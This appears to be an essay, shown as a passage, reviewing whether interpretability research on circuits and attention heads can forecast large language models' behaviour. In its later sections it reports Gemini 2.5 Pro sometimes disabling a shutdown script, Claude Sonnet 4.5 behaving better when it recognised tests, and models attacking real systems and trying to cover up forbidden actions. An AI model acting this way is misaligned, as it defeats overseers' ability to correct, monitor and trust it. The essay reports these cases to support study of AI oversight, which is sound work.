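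They used two automated methods, EAP-IG and RelP, which both estimate the importance of every component without removing each one in turn. EAP-IG relies on gradients, while RelP replaces them with a signal that it passes back through the layers by a different set of rules. For each of 1,000 examples, Li and Subramani took the top 10 per cent of components, and they defined a task's circuit as the components that appeared in at least half of these lists. They then measured

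specificity gap = accuracy lost when removing the task's own circuit − average accuracy lost when removing another task's circuit

| | Whole heads and MLP blocks, EAP-IG | Whole heads and MLP blocks, RelP | Single neurons, EAP-IG | Single neurons, RelP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specificity gap, in percentage points | 0.7 | 5.4 | 29.4 | 26.8 |
| Median share of an example's circuit that belongs to the task's circuit | 88.6% | 78.4% | 3.9% | 4.5% |

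With EAP-IG, removing the circuit for a task such as addition hurt performance on that task hardly more, on average, than removing the circuit for an unrelated task. Circuits made of single neurons were far more specific to their task, but they barely recurred from one example to the next. A forecaster would want a circuit that is both specific to the task and stable across examples, and neither kind of circuit was both.

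Which components a circuit contained also depended more on the method than on the task. Li and Subramani measured overlap as the number of components in both circuits divided by the number in either. The two methods' circuits for the same task had an average overlap of 0.23, while the EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks had an overlap of 0.56. If each circuit had 20 components, the circuits from the two methods would share seven or eight, and those for the two tasks would share about 14.

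The lack of specificity is partly due to MLP blocks that the circuits share. In Llama-3.2-3B, 17 components appeared in the EAP-IG circuits for all six tasks, and 14 of them were whole MLP blocks. Zeroing a whole MLP block is likely to damage almost anything a model does. The result is therefore a stronger objection to automatically extracted circuits than to small sets of heads with a known function. Still, anyone who claims to have found the circuit for a task should also report how removing it affects other tasks.

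Even the way circuits are compared can make them look similar. In *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, Sheng and Fu (2026) trained transformers with about 416 million parameters to choose the next step of a formal proof. Two versions of the model seemed to share many of their ten most important heads. But some heads had equal scores, and the software always broke ties the same way. When they broke the ties at random, the overlap fell sharply.

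They also found that some components appeared in the circuits for proofs that combine two rules but not in the circuits for the separate rules. Removing these components from a model with most of its weights fixed at zero reduced accuracy on the combined proofs but had little effect on accuracy on the simpler ones. So circuits can be specific to one type of proof, at least in a model trained to have few connections on tasks with a known structure.

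### Predicting from a pattern that is not the cause

A description can also predict behaviour well without accounting for any of it. Li and colleagues used attention patterns to predict which of two rules a network would apply to unfamiliar strings of brackets, but then found that some of the heads with those patterns worked against the predicted rule.

These heads track whether closing brackets have outnumbered opening ones at any point, which would break the nesting rule. Some always attend to the points where this happens. Others, called sign-matching heads, do so only if the whole string also has too many closing brackets, and otherwise attend to the remaining points. Both types were associated with the nesting rule. When Li and colleagues forced all heads to spread their attention evenly, networks with the first type applied the rule less accurately, as one would expect, but networks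 with sign-matching heads applied it more accurately. Among the networks with heads that tracked nesting in familiar strings, 81 per cent had only sign-matching ones, so the most common indicator of the rule was an attention pattern that interfered with it.

In 79 small language models trained to turn statements into questions, attention heads that attended to the main auxiliary verb predicted whether a model would use sentence structure on new kinds of sentences, but removing this attention pattern left the model's behaviour essentially unchanged.

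An attention pattern can reliably indicate which rule a network has learned and still be a bad guide to the effect of removing that pattern. Li and colleagues compare this to genetics, where red hair is associated with a different response to painkillers. A doctor could use hair colour to predict the response, but dyeing the hair would not change it. For sign-matching heads, a forecast based on the attention pattern would have got the direction of the ablation's effect wrong.

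A pattern can still be useful for prediction when an ablation fails to support a causal account. But Li and colleagues could make such predictions only after training hundreds of similar networks to find out which patterns go with which rule.

Their ablations also show that results on one kind of input may not carry over to another. Spreading attention evenly lowered accuracy on familiar strings by only 0.6 per cent on average but had large effects on unfamiliar ones, and the correlation between the two effects was just 0.24. The networks may have backup mechanisms that work only on familiar inputs. A figure such as 89 per cent of the loss recovered may therefore be quite different on other text.

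### Pass marks set before the analysis

If researchers decide what percentage is enough only after seeing the score, they can call 35 per cent "a substantial part" of the behaviour. In *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (McCann, 2026), an independent researcher set four numerical pass marks before the analysis. The network studied was a two-layer transformer with 104,448 parameters. It read strings of three types of bracket and output each bracket's type, the nesting depth and whether the string was still valid.

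| What the test compares | Pass mark | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Output probabilities (divergence) | Below 0.0001 | 0.000174 |
| Weights (mean squared error) | Below 0.001 | 0 |
| Effects of altering single components (correlation) | Above 0.99 | 0.9996 |
| Loss from removing single components (correlation) | Above 0.99 | 0.9997 |

The network missed the first mark by a factor of 1.74 and seems to have passed the other three easily, but McCann acknowledges that those passes are trivial. The "description" was the trained network itself, with some of its weights merged and labels added for what each part does, so its weights were bound to match. The predicted effects came from integrated gradients, a method that is mathematically guaranteed to reproduce the measured effects almost exactly, whether or not the labels are right.

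McCann originally planned to use a prediction method based on a single gradient, which needed less compute. Its correlations with the measured effects ranged from −0.63 to 0.59 across five networks, far below the pass mark, and McCann replaced it. The change was technically justified, because gradients are small and noisy at the end of training. But fixing the pass mark in advance offers little protection if the researcher can replace the prediction method after it fails.

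Even the one substantive test provides little evidence about the mechanism. It compared the network's outputs with the correct answers from an exact algorithm, so a network that solved the task in a completely different way could also have passed. The pass mark did make the failure hard to dismiss, and McCann traced most of the error to uncertainty about nesting depth.

A harder test used the analysis of one network to predict component effects in four others, which McCann had trained from different random starts with the same input and output weights. Three of the four met the pass mark for behaviour. However, even after McCann matched the networks' components as closely as possible, the predicted and measured effects of removing components correlated at only 0.52 to 0.69. Knowing every weight of one network was therefore a poor guide to which components mattered most in another that behaved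 almost identically. The correlations are imprecise because each comparison covered only ten components, but all four are far below 0.99.

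## Why circuit findings rarely become numerical forecasts for the largest models

Someone forecasting the behaviour of a new large model starts with less than McCann, who at least had every weight of a similar network. She may have circuit studies of smaller models and a description of the new architecture, and from these she has to work out four things:

1. Which heads the model will have.
2. How strongly each of them will act on a given prompt.
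3. How their effects will combine.
4. How often the resulting change in output scores will change what the model does.

### From heads to a rate of behaviour

Existing work gives a rough idea of where to look for the heads involved in in-context learning. Yin and Steinhardt found induction heads mostly in the early and middle layers and function-vector heads slightly deeper, but a forecaster can't tell from this how many there will be or which of a model's thousands of heads they are. Gao and Gao's attention forecasts are probably the best results on the strength of individual heads, but they fitted their constants to those same heads, which nobody can do for a model that does not exist yet. Combining the heads' effects is harder still, because self-repair means the effects don't simply add up.

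Even a perfect figure for the combined effect is not yet a rate of behaviour. Suppose the heads raise the log-odds of some answer by one unit. This multiplies the odds by e, or about 2.72, but what it does to the probability depends on where the model started:

| Probability before | Log-odds before | Log-odds after | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 1 | 73% |
| 10% | −2.20 | −1.20 | 23% |
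| 1% | −4.60 | −3.60 | 2.7% |
| 0.01% | −9.21 | −8.21 | 0.027% |

The same heads add 23 percentage points to a probability of 50 per cent and less than 2 points to a probability of 1 per cent. The starting probability comes from the rest of the model, so a description of the circuit doesn't include it. Bigelow and colleagues' tipping-point formula also needs a starting point, which they estimate from each model's behaviour.

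Averaging log-odds across prompts can also make forecasts wrong. Suppose the log-odds of an answer are 0 on half of the prompts and −6 on the other half. The model gives that answer 25 per cent of the time, and raising the log-odds by one unit on every prompt increases this to 37 per cent. A forecaster who knew only the average log-odds, −3, would predict a rise from 5 to 12 per cent.

A forecaster also needs to know how the model picks its tokens. If it always gives the likelier of two answers, raising one answer's probability from 49 to 51 per cent changes its output, but raising it from 1 to 2.7 per cent does not. Many uses of large models also involve long answers or many actions in a row. If a behaviour takes ten steps and the model takes each with a probability of 0.90, it completes all ten 35 per cent of the time. Raising the probability of each step to 0.95 increases that to 60 per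 cent.

An early mistake carries through to the end because each calculation uses the result of the one before. A precise estimate of a head's strength is useless if the new model does the task with other heads. Smaller errors can also make the forecast badly wrong because they multiply. Suppose the heads raise the log-odds by 4 units, from −4 to 0, so that the true rate is 50 per cent. A forecaster who underestimates the number of heads, their average strength and the share of the effect that survives self-repair by 20 per cent each will expect a rise of 0.8³ × 4, or 2.05, and forecast a rate of 12 per cent. If she overestimates all three by 20 per cent, she will forecast 95 per cent. Errors in opposite directions would partly cancel, but she can't know in advance that they will. Her errors would probably be larger than 20 per cent, given how differently the same ablation affected Crosbie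 and Shutova's two models on the letter task.

### Cost and access

The most concrete explanation for the lack of such forecasts is the amount of compute required. Olsson and colleagues estimate that disabling every head in turn takes compute proportional to N^1.33, where N is the number of parameters, because each run of the model takes compute proportional to N and the number of heads grows roughly as N^0.33. A model 1,000 times larger therefore has about ten times as many heads, and each takes 1,000 times as much compute to test, so testing them all takes about 10,000 times as much. The compute needed to test every pair of heads would grow about 100,000-fold.

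A large developer can test a model's heads one at a time, but cannot find out by brute force how they combine. Suppose a model has 10,000 heads and was trained on 10 trillion tokens. Olsson and colleagues tested each ablation on 10,000 examples. With texts of 512 tokens, doing this for every head means running the model over 51 billion tokens. Training takes roughly three times as much computation per token as running the model, so the tests would use less than 0.2 per cent of the computation used in training. Repeating them at 50 checkpoints would raise the figure to about 8.5 per cent. Testing all 50 million pairs of heads just once would take more than eight times as much computation as training the model.

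Some methods need less compute. EAP-IG, one of the two that Li and Subramani used, takes the difference in a component's activation between two prompts and multiplies it by the gradient of the model's score, averaged over several points between the prompts. This scores every component at once, which saves a lot of compute because their models had up to 1,188 heads and MLP blocks and up to 350,208 neurons. But the average rank correlation between the scores from EAP-IG and those from RelP, the other method, was only 0.36 on the same examples, so the two can't both be a good guide to what the components do.

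Closed weights are a stricter barrier, because researchers can't disable a head in a model they can reach only through a chat window. Missing checkpoints are also a barrier. Li and Subramani used public checkpoints from the whole pretraining run of OLMo-2-1B, an open model, to check how consistently it used the same components for different examples of a task. Consistency peaked within the first 32 billion tokens and then declined. Someone with only the finished model could not have discovered this decline, and someone who traced a circuit early in training would have overestimated how consistent it would remain.

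However, developers have their own weights and checkpoints, so lack of access can't explain why they haven't produced these forecasts either. MiniMax had both for M2 but did not trust its search for induction and retrieval heads. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google DeepMind researchers investigated their company's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which sometimes disabled a script that was going to shut it down. Methods that look inside the model needed a lot of resources at that size, so the researchers began by reading its written reasoning. This suggested that the model was confused, because it could not both finish its maths problems and allow the shutdown. If so, a clearer instruction should remove the behaviour. They told the model that shutdown took absolute precedence, and it then always complied. The researchers had correctly predicted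 the behaviour of a very large model without analysing its attention heads.

### What more computing power would not remove

A larger budget would let researchers analyse larger models, but the next model may be even larger, and its mechanisms may differ. Yin and Steinhardt think their results challenge strong versions of universality, the idea that different networks learn the same components for the same problem. The balance between induction heads and function-vector heads shifted too much with model size to fit those versions. Some circuits can't be studied in small models. The 7-billion-parameter version of Chinchilla could not match multiple-choice answers to their letters, so researchers had no working circuit to extrapolate from.

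The best counter-evidence is that some quantities change smoothly with model size or not at all. The formula for when induction heads form has no term for model size, and in the four Qwen models Gao and Gao studied, the influence of the examples rose with each increase in size. A forecaster could fit a curve to such figures and extend it, as developers do with the loss. But the combined effect of the brake heads in the same four models increased up to 4 billion parameters and then decreased, so in that study, at least, the behaviour was easier to extrapolate than the components that produced it.

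Attention heads may also be the wrong units to count. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues argue in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) that networks do not naturally divide into architectural parts such as heads, neurons and layers. If a mechanism is spread over parts of many heads, a list of heads will describe it badly, no matter how much computing power went into making the list. The case for counting heads is strongest for induction, where a few heads often account for much of the copying, and weaker for function vectors, which needed half of all the heads in one version of Mistral-7B.

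Training after pretraining, which teaches models to follow instructions and often to reason at length before answering, adds another source of error. Gao and Gao expected instruction tuning to strengthen only the influence of the labels' meaning, but the influence of the examples grew about as much. Sun, however, reports that later training could hardly change the long-range attention patterns that M2 had formed early in pretraining. Both observations can be right if heads mostly keep their functions while the strength of their effects changes. A forecaster could then rely on an early map of the heads but would have to estimate their strengths again after each stage of training. With enough computing power, she could measure them instead, but only after the stage was over, which is too late to forecast its effects.

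A well-trained model may also behave differently when it recognises a test. Nanda and colleagues report that when Anthropic ran its existing alignment tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of misaligned behaviour unexpectedly dropped to zero, because the model had become much better at noticing tests and chose the most ethical action when it did. When a team led by Jack Lindsey subtracted a vector that represents awareness of being tested, the rate rose to about 8 per cent. Any forecast for such a model has to specify whether it covers tests or ordinary use, and test results can confirm only a forecast about tests.

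Finally, more computing power makes it easier to measure how often a behaviour occurs by running the model and counting, instead of predicting the rate from circuits. If a behaviour occurs on 1 per cent of prompts, testing 10,000 random prompts gives its rate to within about 0.2 percentage points. No circuit-based forecast for a language model comes near that precision. Deriving a rate from the attention heads is therefore useful mainly where counting fails, which is also where a forecast is hardest to check: before the model exists, when the behaviour is too rare to appear in tests, or when the model can detect that it is being tested.

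### Little to gain from a forecast that fails

Researchers' incentives may partly explain the lack of numerical forecasts. A paper that traces a circuit and explains a known behaviour counts as a success, while one whose forecast turns out wrong looks like a failure. The evidence for this explanation is circumstantial. Nadaf recorded numerical forecasts in advance, as did Gao and Gao, but few others have, and neither study went beyond 9 billion parameters.

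DeepMind's work on sparse autoencoders shows how a field can measure its progress without making risky predictions. A sparse autoencoder approximates a model's activations as a combination of a few features drawn from a large set, ideally each with a clear meaning. Nanda and colleagues spent much of 2024 on them and judged new versions by how closely a given number of features could reproduce the original activations. They later said they didn't know how to interpret the reconstruction error, or how low it had to be for the features to be useful. They learned far more from predictions about practical tasks. For instance, they expected a classifier built on a few interpretable features to hold up better on unfamiliar data, but it mostly did not. They later cut back their research on sparse autoencoders.

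The episode is also a reason not to put too much blame on incentives. The team published its disappointing results, and the post has probably had more influence than another improved autoencoder would have had. Anyone who could reliably forecast a large model's behaviour from its attention heads would have good reason to publish the forecasts. When researchers did make numerical forecasts, they were often wrong. None of Nadaf's 12 ranges, for example, contained the average result. Researchers probably publish few such forecasts mostly because they can't yet make good ones. Better incentives would still help, because researchers can learn from failed forecasts which part of the calculation went wrong.

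### What interpretability should aim for

Whether this is a serious failure depends on what the research is for. Sharkey and colleagues, 29 researchers from companies, universities and nonprofits, say that people understand how a network makes decisions if knowing its mechanisms lets them predict what it will do, "even on arbitrary inputs", or achieve some other practical aim. The field's aims, they write, include predicting how models will act in unseen situations and when they will learn particular abilities. They concede that the field has a long way to go. In one of their examples, a small transformer learned to do modular addition (adding on a clock face) with Fourier transforms, and researchers understood this strategy only afterwards.

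Because the definition uses "or", a team can meet it by being able to either steer a model or predict it, without doing both. Nanda and Lindsey are both among the 29, although the programmes they have since described put much more weight on practical use than on complete explanation.

In 2022, Olsson and colleagues said they aimed to reverse-engineer whole frontier language models, with hundreds of layers and up to trillions of parameters. One of their main reasons was to anticipate safety problems in more powerful models that did not yet exist. Some abilities appear abruptly in training, so a dangerous one might too, and in-context learning makes it hard to know how a model will behave after a long prompt. They hoped that the phase change could connect the study of single components with the smooth laws that describe how loss falls as models grow. A complete account of a model would also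 cover inputs that nobody has thought to test.

In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott (2025) argue that large models probably can't be explained from their smallest parts upwards. They see these models as complex systems with countless weak interactions, and scientists don't explain such systems that way. Meteorologists, for example, don't trace every molecule in the air. The weights of an advanced model fill terabytes, while an explanation that a person can hold in mind fills perhaps a kilobyte. If such a short explanation were enough, the model itself could presumably have been much smaller. Compression also discards the edge cases, where Hendrycks and Hiscott expect many of the risks. They call the returns from more than a decade of interpretability research "roughly nonexistent" and cite the Chinchilla study, which took months of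 intensive work and produced a description that failed when the format of the questions changed slightly.

Chinchilla supports their point about edge cases, but the weather comparison helps them less, because meteorologists have long calculated forecasts from equations for pressure, heat and wind, which are also mechanisms, at a coarser scale than molecules. A forecast also doesn't require a summary of the whole model. Predicting how often a model will follow flipped labels takes only the few quantities that determine that behaviour, and a kilobyte could be enough to hold them. Defenders of the ambitious programme can add that people don't need to hold the explanation in their heads if a computer can check it and calculate with it.

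Hendrycks and Hiscott propose working from the top down, with patterns of activity across many neurons as the basic unit. One of their arguments is that models often behave much the same after researchers remove entire layers, so the organisation of the parts must matter more than any one part. The record of numerical forecasts so far partly supports them. The formulas of Wurgaft and Bigelow and their colleagues describe competing strategies and shifts between personas without reference to attention heads, and they predict magnitudes better than any circuit account of a language model does. But working with directions in the activations doesn't guarantee good forecasts. Da Silva and colleagues could not explain why function vectors, which are such directions, worked in some models and not in others.

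Nanda and colleagues take a position between the two. In December 2025 they announced that their team had given up on complete reverse-engineering because it still felt far out of reach. They argue that partial understanding has nonetheless been useful, for example in uncovering a goal that other researchers had hidden in a model and in correcting the tests of Sonnet 4.5. They recommend that researchers choose a problem that matters for safety, find a measurable "proxy task" that tracks progress on it, and try the simplest method first. They do not say that ambitious work should stop, and they would welcome a complex method if it verifiably worked.

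This approach leaves room for forecasting, because Nanda and colleagues say that when the aim is to understand something, the proxy task can be a falsifiable prediction from the hypothesis. They are wary of making such predictions about toy models or very small language models like GPT-2 small, because they think these are so far from frontier systems that researchers may end up studying quirks of the small models. That concern would rule out most of the settings in which circuits have yielded accurate numbers, or at least require researchers to explain why their results should matter for larger models.

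The post by Nanda and colleagues has drawn criticism from both directions. One comment, evidently by Hendrycks, thanks Nanda for changing course openly and calls the outcome "entirely foreseeable". Another commenter objects that important discoveries usually come from curiosity, and that Newton and Darwin could not have said in advance what theirs would be good for. Nanda and colleagues reply that this might be true and that their own team is divided on it. They still think curiosity-driven work attracts more researchers than its value justifies, so the next researcher choosing what to work on should lean away from it.

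Two less prominent critiques concern the proxy tasks. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* argues that interpretability methods have to compete on these tasks with simpler methods that ignore the model's insides, so the work that survives may not be the work that produced understanding. Amer (2026), in *Balancing Rigor and Utility*, broadly supports the new direction but finds no account of how researchers would notice that a proxy task had stopped tracking the real goal. Nanda and colleagues acknowledge this danger, noting that a lie detector that responds only to explicit admissions could score perfectly on a benchmark and still miss strategic deception. They propose to keep looking for ways in which the proxy could mislead, but Amer objects that they don't say when or how. Numerical forecasts from a mechanism would partly answer both critiques, since understanding the mechanism helps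 researchers make them and a wrong forecast is hard to overlook. They would not help if researchers chose only behaviours that are easy to forecast.

Anthropic's interpretability team has since moved in the same direction as DeepMind's. In December, Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team had previously aimed to fully understand models' mechanisms by breaking them into parts and describing how the parts interact. Over the past year, it had turned towards work likely to affect safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, along with research that describes models at other levels of abstraction. Lindsey gives practical reasons for the change. Models increasingly solve problems without writing out their reasoning, so the company needs ways to monitor what happens inside them. It also needs to find out why its models have attacked real systems or tried to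 cover up forbidden actions. Such investigations begin with behaviour someone has already seen. But Lindsey also wants interpretability to help anticipate how training will shape a model's alignment, which would require predicting behaviour before it appears.
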